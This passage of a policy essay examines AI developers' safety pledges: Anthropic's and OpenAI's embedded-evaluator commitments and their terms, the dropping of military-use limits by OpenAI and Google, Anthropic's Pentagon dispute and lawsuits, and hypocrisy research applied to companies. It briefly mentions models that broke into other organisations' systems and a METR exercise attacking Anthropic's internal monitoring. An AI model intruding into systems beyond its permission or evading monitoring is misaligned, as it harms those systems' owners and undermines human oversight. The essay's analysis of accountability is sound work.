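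Pressure also came from inside the companies. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that 1,224 employees of leading developers signed an open letter in July about being able to pace AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. On 9 September, three days before the essay, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Amodei didn't mention him in the essay. The resignation might have affected when Anthropic published, but probably not what it offered, because a company is unlikely to work out an arrangement like this in three days.

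Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. Outside inspection might reassure investors who worry about a disaster or a government crackdown, but a call to slow down could just as easily put them off.

A comparison with other developers suggests that the incidents explain the pledges better than the criticism does. The Future of Life Institute had faulted Google DeepMind and Meta over their pause commitments too. But Tom's Guide names only Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose models had broken into other organisations' systems, as having committed to embedded evaluators. Four companies are too few to prove much, but if complaints about pause commitments had been enough, we would expect Google DeepMind and Meta to have made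 the pledge too.

Anthropic was presumably the immediate cause of OpenAI's pledge. Altman replied within hours in a post that named Amodei and said he agreed with him. Rivals can thus spread a pledge as well as undermine one, at least if it is easy to match.

Anthropic and OpenAI were both promising more of something they already did, which is easier than promising something new. METR's *Updates* page lists a review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025 and an exercise in March 2026 in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. OpenAI had supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4.

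### What they had done by December 2026

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. The choice was awkward because Anthropic pays for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses.

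The arrangement with METR is closer to what Amodei described. By October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic is also developing lower tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, needs the company's approval to publish.

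Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. One of its sources said Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. The evaluators had leverage because Amodei had already publicly promised that they would be free to publish.

OpenAI took longer and offered less, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. The table compares both companies' arrangements with the pledge.

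| What the pledge called for | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-like access | Roughly that of internal risk teams | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the project |
| Ongoing presence | Six people based at the company | Short projects, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Checking whether the company keeps its commitments | METR can report on risks, incidents and practices | Not the subject of any of the four projects |
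| Freedom to publish | Narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Varies; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Some of OpenAI's conditions are reasonable. It can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Others are more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR's main project covers a single training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR had proposed.

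Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said it was retreating from Altman's pledge. They have a grievance, but they had also seen the process from the inside. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and he says nobody had a good answer. Balesni could cite the pledge when he objected, but it evidently didn't determine how much access the auditors got.

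OpenAI said the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it and other developers had signed in late September. The accord calls for independent assessment of their safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* takes OpenAI's statement as an admission that political pressure forced it to sign the agreements, but OpenAI didn't say that. California's lawsuit can't have prompted the agreements, because the state filed it on the day OpenAI signed them, but the state's investigation, which began in September, might have.

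Mowshowitz finds it telling that OpenAI cited the accord and left out Altman's pledge. A company that cites only the looser of two promises can keep that one and let the stricter one lapse without announcing a withdrawal. It is too early to say that this has happened, because OpenAI calls these projects a first phase and Transluce is due to return in early 2027 with broader access. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called the work with METR extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were reasonable as a first step.

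METR's reports of 5 November on Anthropic show how publication terms similar to those in the new pledge work in practice. The reports did not result from the pledge; Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the work began well before it and was separate. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. These terms allowed METR to publish its disagreement with Anthropic about the research threshold, but most of METR's best evidence stayed secret.

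In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed a law requiring embedded evaluators. He describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. Until then, Anthropic could end the arrangement without breaking any law, and the main deterrent would be the reaction to another dropped pledge.

### What the successes have in common

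None of the companies had to give up much. xAI had to finish a document, Google had to write up tests that it said it had already done, and OpenAI had to abandon a threat that it said it had never carried out. Embedded evaluators are more of a burden, because they might leak trade secrets or publish something embarrassing, but they don't stop a company from training or selling a model. These cases match the pledge example, in which scrutiny makes companies keep promises that are easy to keep. But ease can't be the whole explanation, because the Seoul signatories that never published a framework could have written one as easily as xAI did.

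Dates and clear wording helped the critics. Anyone could see that the 10 May deadline had passed. Google had promised to report on major releases without defining exactly what a release was, and it used that ambiguity. Altman's pledge had no deadline, so two months later OpenAI could present a set of short projects as a beginning.

The critic's prominence seems to matter less. The Midas Project criticized xAI by name, but Steven Adler and the Financial Times were just as specific about OpenAI's fine-tuning tests, and OpenAI dropped its promise to run them.

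Whether the company needs its critics, or the people listening to them, may matter more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. OpenAI's exit terms angered the employees it depended on, and it gave way in days. Amodei says that Anthropic has long used recruitment to put pressure on its rivals. When candidates join because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Even so, a company that loses a recruit over a safety practice can win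 the next one by adopting it, whereas dropping a pledge would make its hiring problem worse.

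## Limits on military use, where companies were pressed to drop them

Critics in the cases so far mostly wanted AI companies to keep or strengthen their safety pledges. A pledge to stay out of some military work also has opponents who think the company has no business making it. Keeping the pledge can satisfy critics who accuse the company of failing to meet it, but it further annoys those who object to the pledge itself, as with political attacks on companies' climate goals.

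In the earlier pledge example, when critics notice 80% of breaches, the company with C = 5 keeps its pledge because keeping it yields −1 and withdrawing yields −2. Suppose opponents of the pledge reduce the company's payoff by 4 for as long as the pledge stands. Keeping it then yields −5, so the company withdraws. Catching more breaches can't prevent this, because the company isn't tempted to cheat. It would keep the pledge only if the penalty for withdrawing were above 5.

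A customer can also lead a company to withdraw a pledge without criticizing anyone, by offering to pay for work the pledge rules out. OpenAI and Google seem to have dropped their military limits mainly because of this milder pressure, whereas Anthropic faced an ultimatum.

### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. Read literally, this ruled out even administrative work for an army. The replacement policy removed the reference to the military. It prohibited using the service to "harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

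OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in a larger rewrite of its policy page and didn't announce the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) made it public two days later. Palazzolo notes in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that hardly anyone had noticed until then.

OpenAI at first said it wanted the page to be clearer and more readable. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, later added that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Army Technology, OpenAI said it was already working with DARPA and that it was unclear whether the old ban on military uses allowed this. OpenAI therefore resolved a possible conflict between its work and its policy by changing the policy.

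Critics had also been asking about OpenAI's ban on military use. In 2023 The Intercept reported that the company would not say whether it would enforce the ban, although the Pentagon and intelligence agencies were increasingly interested in the technology. Judging by custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform, military staff appeared to be using it already for administrative work. This criticism pressed OpenAI to keep the pledge and came before the withdrawal, so it could have contributed. But OpenAI's stated wish to enter the defence market was a stronger reason to drop the ban.

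The new wording was also harder to breach. Felix declined to say whether it covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI, thought it allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as the company didn't help develop weapons in a narrow sense. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about military risks with OpenAI researchers, said the new policy emphasised complying with the law, which permits a great deal of warfare.

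### Google's weapons and surveillance exclusions

Google's pledge arose from employee protests in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts that Google let the contract lapse and published principles limiting its future work. *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* adds that the pledge set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft.

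Google's principles listed four entries under "Applications we will not pursue". Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons* quotes the one on weapons, which covered technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The others ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that went against principles of international law.

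On 4 February 2025, Google removed the whole section, which had ruled out weapons contracts. In its place, Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). A weapons contract could satisfy that promise if Google supervised it carefully.

Bloomberg reporters found the change by comparing the page with screenshots of the earlier version. When they asked Google about it, the company sent them a blog post from the same day, which argued that democracies should lead in AI development (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). The post didn't mention the promises Google had removed, according to The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025). Google announced new principles without saying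 which old ones it had dropped, so this counts as a quiet withdrawal under the test suggested earlier for OpenAI's 2025 framework.

The timing suggests that politics mattered, since Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks before. The company also had commercial reasons. The July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic gradually reversed their bans on military work and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships.

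Employee pressure helped create Google's pledge, which lasted more than six years. Employees could presumably have protested again when Google removed it, but the company evidently accepted that risk. This case doesn't fit the theory that companies withdraw pledges because they are criticized for breaking them. A change in what Google could gain from the government explains the removal better.

### Anthropic's two limits

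Anthropic was a military supplier before its dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

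The usage terms for this work were looser than those for ordinary customers. They permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used its models.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Under this pressure, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions it cared about most.

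In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that existing law doesn't adequately protect Americans from surveillance by AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine these into a full picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved, mainly on practical grounds. He accepted that they might one day become critical to national defence, but said current models were too unreliable. Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable, but the department hadn't accepted.

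The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that could force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

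Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

### What the refusal cost

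The department ended its deals with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and told its other contractors not to subcontract work to the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers. The department never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act against the company.

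The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department, so it did not affect most customers.

Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation, but no court has confirmed the figure. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report, says that Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion from investors when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. A smaller company with the same principles might not have survived long enough to test them in court.

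The day after the listing, Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, complained on CNBC that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Lin's account, in which Anthropic had refused only two uses. Michael may have been describing the older terms, or reading the limit on autonomous warfare very broadly.

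### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts on 9 March, because the department had used two laws to designate it. Lin granted the company interim relief on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She wrote that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". She noted that the department had pursued a deal with Anthropic immediately after calling it a risk, and that officials were still discussing collaboration on its newer model, Mythos.

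Lin left the department free to reject the limits and choose another supplier, but it could not impose sweeping penalties on a company for criticising it.

The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude so that it would not perform national security tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

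The courts also differed over how much control Anthropic has. Lin found that the company had no access to Claude once the department had installed it. The appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

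On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought the court would probably agree to hear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). At the end of November, the designation that Lin had struck down was still void, and the other designation still kept Claude out of defence work.

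If the appeals ruling stands, a company that openly limits military use risks exclusion even when it acts in good faith. Other developers could respond by leaving such limits out of their contracts, which would be a loss even if nobody accused them of breaking a promise.

### Critics on both sides

The clearest criticism of Anthropic for limiting military use came from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. It argued that a supplier may decline the government's business, but can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The argument has some force, because voters can remove a president who misuses AI in war but can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The reply is that the Pentagon knew about the limits when it signed the contract and could have bought from someone else.

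Other critics thought Anthropic was too willing to work with the military. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers acknowledged Anthropic's two limits but objected to its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. The reviewers recommended stronger safeguards for military use. Freedom Bunker cites CNBC's reporting that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

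Supporting a war doesn't necessarily breach either limit, since Anthropic had never promised to stay out of wars. The reviewers object that the pledge is too narrow. Anthropic could have answered that objection only by promising more, which would have antagonised the Pentagon further.

### Why Anthropic held out

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Google, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the limit appeared | Usage policy on its website | Statement of principles on its website | Contract terms for military users |
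| Main pressure to drop it | Its wish for national security work | Defence business and a new administration | An ultimatum from its customer |
| Price of keeping it | Business it couldn't pursue | Business it couldn't pursue | Lost contracts and exclusion from defence work |
| Who might have punished its removal | Journalists and AI researchers | Employees and civil liberties groups | Employees, recruits and safety advocates |
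| Result | Narrower ban, unannounced | General principles, with no mention of what went | Most restrictions dropped, two kept |

Anthropic stood to lose more by keeping its limits than any other company in the table, yet it was the only one that kept them. It probably also had the most to lose by dropping them. Anthropic had told the department that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and many of its staff had joined for that purpose. Employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

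The ultimatum may have made it harder for Anthropic to give way. If the company had loosened its terms during private talks, few people would have noticed. By 26 February newspapers had covered the dispute for weeks, and accepting Hegseth's terms would have looked like surrender. Officials who want a company to drop a pledge may therefore do better by asking privately.

Putting a limit in a contract makes it harder to change unnoticed, but also gives the customer a reason to fight it. OpenAI and Google could edit their web pages without consulting anyone, whereas Anthropic's customer had agreed to the limits and would have known immediately if they changed. But those limits also constrained a powerful customer, while a general principle on a website is easier for everybody to ignore.

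Anthropic could also have chosen vaguer terms. OpenAI amended its agreement with the department around the same time and claimed that the new terms prohibited domestic surveillance. Sceptics thought the wording might still allow it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. If they were right, OpenAI kept the department as a customer while only appearing to rule out such surveillance.

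### Did the dispute cause Anthropic to drop its pause commitment?

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, without the old pause commitment, on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Press reports carried a denial that the change and the ultimatum were connected. The company would have had reason to deny a link even if there was one, but the dates support the denial, because staff were already discussing something like version 3.0 in January 2025, months before the Pentagon demanded all lawful uses.

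The Pentagon wanted freedom to use the models it already had, and dropping the pause commitment wouldn't have given it that. If Anthropic had been trying to placate Hegseth, it would have made little sense to give up an unrelated promise and then refuse his demand two days later.

The dispute could still have affected when Anthropic published the new policy, or made its leaders more pessimistic about regulation. Anthropic cited the political climate as a reason for the change. But the Center for AI Safety, which covered both events in the same newsletter and criticised the new policy, attributed the change to competition with other developers.

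Competition was also an argument for giving in to the Pentagon. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, so its refusal might not prevent the uses it objected to. Anthropic found this kind of reasoning persuasive for the pause commitment but rejected it for the military limits. What it stood to lose by keeping each promise probably explains much of the difference. Keeping the military limits lost Anthropic one very large customer and some of that customer's contractors, while a pause could have left it behind its rivals in every market at once.

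## How a company's pledge differs from a person's consistency

Showing people that their conduct contradicts their words often leads them to behave better, so many people expect the same of companies. Psychologists have produced this effect in experiments, but only under fairly particular conditions, few of which apply to a company criticised for breaking a safety pledge.

### Experiments that made people feel like hypocrites

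Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two of their thoughts conflict, such as "I tell others to save water" and "I take long showers". According to *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, this discomfort motivates people to restore consistency and to avoid information that would make the conflict worse. Under the theory, they don't have to change their behavior to restore consistency. Someone who takes long showers could instead decide that saving water matters less.

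Elliot Aronson, Jeff Stone and their colleagues devised a procedure to push people towards changing their behaviour. In *Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms* (1991), Aronson, Fried and Stone reminded college students of times they had failed to use condoms, then had them persuade others that condoms were important for preventing AIDS. These students expressed stronger intentions to use condoms than the control groups did.

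Stone, Aronson and colleagues measured condom purchases in *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms* (1994) because intentions are easy to declare. Some participants recorded a video urging people to use condoms and then listed occasions when they hadn't used one. Others did only one of these things, or neither. When the researchers offered condoms for sale afterwards, 83% of those who had done both bought some, compared with between a third and a half in each of the other groups.

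Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues (1992), in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, tried the procedure on women using a campus swimming pool. A researcher asked some of them about times they had wasted water and had them sign a flyer urging others to take shorter showers. A second researcher secretly timed the women's showers. Those who did both averaged 3 minutes 41 seconds, compared with 5 minutes for those who had only seen a sign, according to Stanford SPARQ's *Revealing Hypocrisy Boosts Water Conservation*. Neither the questions nor the flyer worked alone.

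The basic effect has held up reasonably well. *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) pooled 29 published and nine unpublished studies and found support for it.

However, the reminder of past failures should be private. Stone told Medical Xpress (2008) that the aim wasn't to humiliate anyone. Hallsworth explains in *The Hypocrisy Trap* (2025) that advocacy works better in public, but exposing the lapse in public backfires because people who fear losing status defend themselves. Guilt tends to change behaviour, but people who feel ashamed make excuses. Even a gentle reminder can go wrong, as in one study where Paris shoppers signed a poster against plastic bags, and those also asked to recall using such bags took more of them at the checkout.

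Watchdogs publicize a company's lapses as widely as they can. So even if a company reacted exactly as a person does, these experiments would give us little reason to expect public criticism to improve its conduct. We might expect it to argue that it had done nothing inconsistent, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The effect can also fade quickly. Hallsworth describes a study in Vietnam in which children watched a video about eating less sugar and wrote a summary of its message for other schools. They then chose sweetened milk less often than children who had watched a video about transport. The effect weakened when the children spent 15 minutes on a questionnaire before choosing. A company takes far longer than that to decide whether to delay an AI model, and it gives up much more by delaying than a person does by cutting 79 seconds from a shower.

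### How audiences judge hypocrites

Criticism can also work by influencing the people who hear it. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. Condemning a misdeed leads listeners to think that the speaker doesn't commit it, and in the experiments it did so more convincingly than a direct claim to behave well.

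In one experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, participants thought worse of a character who illegally downloaded music for condemning the practice than for falsely denying doing it. In another experiment, some characters condemned a misdeed but admitted that they sometimes committed it. Participants judged these "honest hypocrites" no more harshly than people who committed the same misdeed and kept quiet.

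A safety pledge describes a company's own future conduct, so a broken pledge is closer to the false denial than to the condemnation. It becomes more like the condemnation if the company also criticises its rivals as careless. The theory best explains anger at pledges that a company never meant to keep. A company that sincerely intended to pause but later found it couldn't afford to did not misrepresent its intentions when it made the pledge.

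But people also penalise sincere changes of mind. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) summarises 15 studies by Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt (2017), with nearly 6,000 participants. In one, nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who had given either a moral reason, such as justice, or a practical one, such as expense, for a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage, and later reversed it. Participants rated the politicians who had given a moral reason as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support. Even participants who agreed with the new position judged them to be hypocrites, though slightly less harshly.

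The effect was modest, and not every study found it. It also appeared with business leaders, including a manager deciding whether to adopt an environmentally friendly supply system. Participants judged leaders most harshly for abandoning a moral position for practical reasons. They thought leaders who changed their minds after a transformative experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, were more courageous but still hypocritical.

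Moral language also has benefits. In a University of Utah article, Kreps says leaders who take a moral stance look inspiring and persuasive at first. In the earlier pledge example, moral language would raise both the benefit of a pledge, B, and the penalty for withdrawing it, W. AI companies present their frameworks as protection against catastrophe, so we expect people to react badly when a company drops part of one and cites competition.

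In research reported by Kellogg Insight, expressing more certainty also made people seem more hypocritical when they contradicted themselves, because the contradiction surprised others more. A company could protect itself by stating its conditions and doubts at the start. But people who admit to moral nuance can be judged even more harshly than hypocrites, according to an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that draws on research by Huppert and colleagues (2023). This risk gives a company a reason to write "we will pause" when it means "we will pause if our rivals do".

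These results seem to conflict with the leniency shown to honest hypocrites. The difference may be that an honest hypocrite still endorses a strict rule while admitting to breaking it, whereas someone who takes a nuanced position loosens the rule itself. Some followers also find it understandable when a leader fails to act on his or her words, according to London Business School's *When leaders change their minds*, which covers research by Daniel Effron and others.

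### What a company lacks

These findings about audiences probably apply fairly well to companies, because people judge companies too. The findings about discomfort apply much less well, because a company has no single conscience.

A company's employees can feel uncomfortable about its conduct, and people are sometimes uneasy when another member of their group acts against the group's beliefs. But the uneasy employees may not decide what the company does. They can also persuade themselves that its conduct is acceptable, or leave, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. Either response can remove their discomfort from the company without changing what it does.

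In the experiments, the people who gave the advice had themselves failed to follow it. Companies divide these roles. Policy staff write a pledge, executives approve it, and engineers with a release date have to carry it out. If the company misses its own standard, the policy staff and the engineers can each honestly say that they did not break a promise they had made.

A small French experiment suggests a partial remedy. In *Being Together in a Situation of Induced Hypocrisy*, Fointiat (2008) asked students to argue for obeying traffic rules and list their own violations, then invited them to hand out road safety flyers. Of those who wrote their arguments individually, 33% volunteered, compared with 25% of students who wrote arguments but listed no violations. When small groups developed the arguments together, 14 of the 22 participants (64%) volunteered. The groups were too small to give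 much confidence in the result, and students handing out flyers are very different from engineers delaying a product. Still, engineers who help write a pledge may take it more seriously than those who first read it after publication.

Fointiat mentions a separate study in which the procedure had no effect on people who recalled many serious violations. If company staff react the same way, a long list of broken promises might influence them less than one well-chosen example.

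A company's staff and leaders also change, so its pledge can pass to people who never argued for it. Karnofsky, for example, led the replacement of Anthropic's pause commitment but did not work there when the company made it. A person's views can change over the years too, but the person who made the promise is still the one deciding whether to keep it.

Executives also have duties to investors, whose money they spend when they keep an expensive promise. This gives them a reason to break a ruinous promise that a person spending his or her own money wouldn't have. The excuse is weaker than it sounds, because courts generally allow directors wide discretion over business decisions, and shareholders also benefit from a company's reputation for keeping promises. Investors who bought shares after the company published a pledge could also have taken it into account. Even so, shareholders who dislike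 a pledge can press for new directors or sell their shares without showing that anyone broke the law.

A company can also change its standard. Someone who has just recorded a video about condoms can't easily decide that condoms don't matter, so buying some is the easiest way to be consistent. For a company, rewriting a policy may take a few months of meetings, while following it could take years of security work. The wish for consistency that led students to buy condoms could therefore lead a company's staff to loosen its promise, and they might feel more honest afterwards. SB 53 makes some of these changes more visible but doesn't forbid them.

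### When talk runs ahead of practice

Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that inconsistency is often how an organisation copes with incompatible demands. It can satisfy one group with what it says and another with what it does. An AI developer might publish a safety policy for people who want restraint and release a new model for investors who want growth. This doesn't require anyone to plan a deception, since different departments may be responding to different groups.

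In Brunsson's account of "organized hypocrisy," a company's talk about safety can compensate for a lack of action, because it satisfies some of the people who would otherwise demand more. This differs from the usual assumption that a company that talks about safety is more likely to act on it. Exposing the gap between talk and action makes it harder to satisfy these people with talk, but the company still faces conflicting demands from them and from investors. If it can no longer please both groups, it may choose the investors and stop talking about safety.

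Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen are more hopeful. Their 2013 paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR), *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, argues that a gap between a company's words and its conduct can stimulate improvement. A company that announces an ideal gives its employees and customers something to measure it against, and its managers have to work out what the ideal requires. If critics demand that a company's words never exceed its conduct, it may stop announcing ideals, much as some certified companies stopped mentioning their environmental credentials.

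Karnofsky's account of the ASL-3 safeguards fits this view, but his account of ASL-4 suggests that talk can be too far ahead of action to have this effect.

The objection is that aspirational talk is also a good excuse for inaction. A company can say for years that it is working towards a goal, particularly if the goal has no deadline. The announcement may satisfy critics who would otherwise have pressed for action, and persuade a government to postpone regulation. The company's managers may believe what they announced and see the announcement itself as progress.

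Both theories start from the same gap between what a company says and what it does, so outsiders have to judge between them by what happens next. If a pledge is leading the company to improve, its staff should be able to cite it to get money, people or a delay, and the gap should narrow. If the pledge is a substitute for action, the company is more likely to cite it when somebody asks it to do more. The early evidence on Altman's promise of "employee-like access" is mixed, because evaluators have received some access but less than he described.

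Companies can also publish an ambitious goal without promising to reach it, as Anthropic does in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Critics can't fairly accuse a company of breaking its word if it misses such a goal, though the company shouldn't ask people to trust the goal as they would a promise.

### Where companies resemble people

A company that breaks a promise can harm those who relied on it, even though a company has no conscience. A researcher who turns down another job because of a safety pledge loses the same opportunity whether the pledge came from an individual or a company. A government that postpones a law because companies have promised to behave well may be unable to pass it later.

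Employees who joined because of a pledge are part of the audience the company wanted to reassure, but they also do much of the work of keeping the pledge. They can notice early that the company is starting to fall short of it, and the company needs their cooperation. An outsider who relied on the same pledge may have neither advantage.

Executives also have personal reputations, which they take with them when they change jobs. Criticism of a company can therefore embarrass them personally, as it did Altman over OpenAI's exit terms. An executive who makes a public promise and then oversees its breach is the closest equivalent to a participant in the hypocrisy experiments, who both gave advice and failed to follow it.

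Critics might therefore do well to contact that executive privately before publishing, especially if the company still has time to keep its promise. This is fairer, and it gives the executive a chance to act without admitting a failure in public. It also gives the company time to edit the promise, so critics should save a copy first.

### What a promise requires when circumstances change

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains promises in terms of assurance in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Suppose Ben wants to be sure of a lift to the airport. Ann knows this and deliberately assures him that she will drive him, and both understand what she is doing. In Scanlon's account, Ann must then drive him unless he releases her or she has a special justification. Warning him in time to find a taxi isn't enough, because Ben wanted to be sure that he had a lift.

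Scanlon also describes a weaker duty that can apply without a promise. If Ann carelessly leads Ben to expect a lift, and he will suffer a significant loss without one, she must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning may be enough, or she could pay for a taxi.

This account applies to a company even if the company has no mind, because people with the authority to speak for it deliberately assure others about what it will do, and those others know that the statements are meant to assure them. It is harder to establish what the company assured them of. Anthropic wrote in its policy that the policy was a living document, so a careful reader could have understood it as a promise to follow the policy until Anthropic openly changed it, and an open change would not break that promise.

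Some employees went further and told Habryka that the policy bound Anthropic. If they had the authority to say so, the company had made a stronger promise. If they didn't, it might still have the weaker duty towards people who relied on what they said. It could meet that duty by announcing changes early and dealing honestly with recruits who had joined because of the pause commitment.

Ben can release Ann from her promise by saying so, but the public can't release a company so easily. A government can release a company from a pledge made only to that government. If the pledge was made to everyone, the company could at least consult the people who relied on it most, such as its employees, before deciding that it is free to change its mind. A clause that lets the company revise the pledge whenever it likes avoids this problem, but gives people much less assurance.

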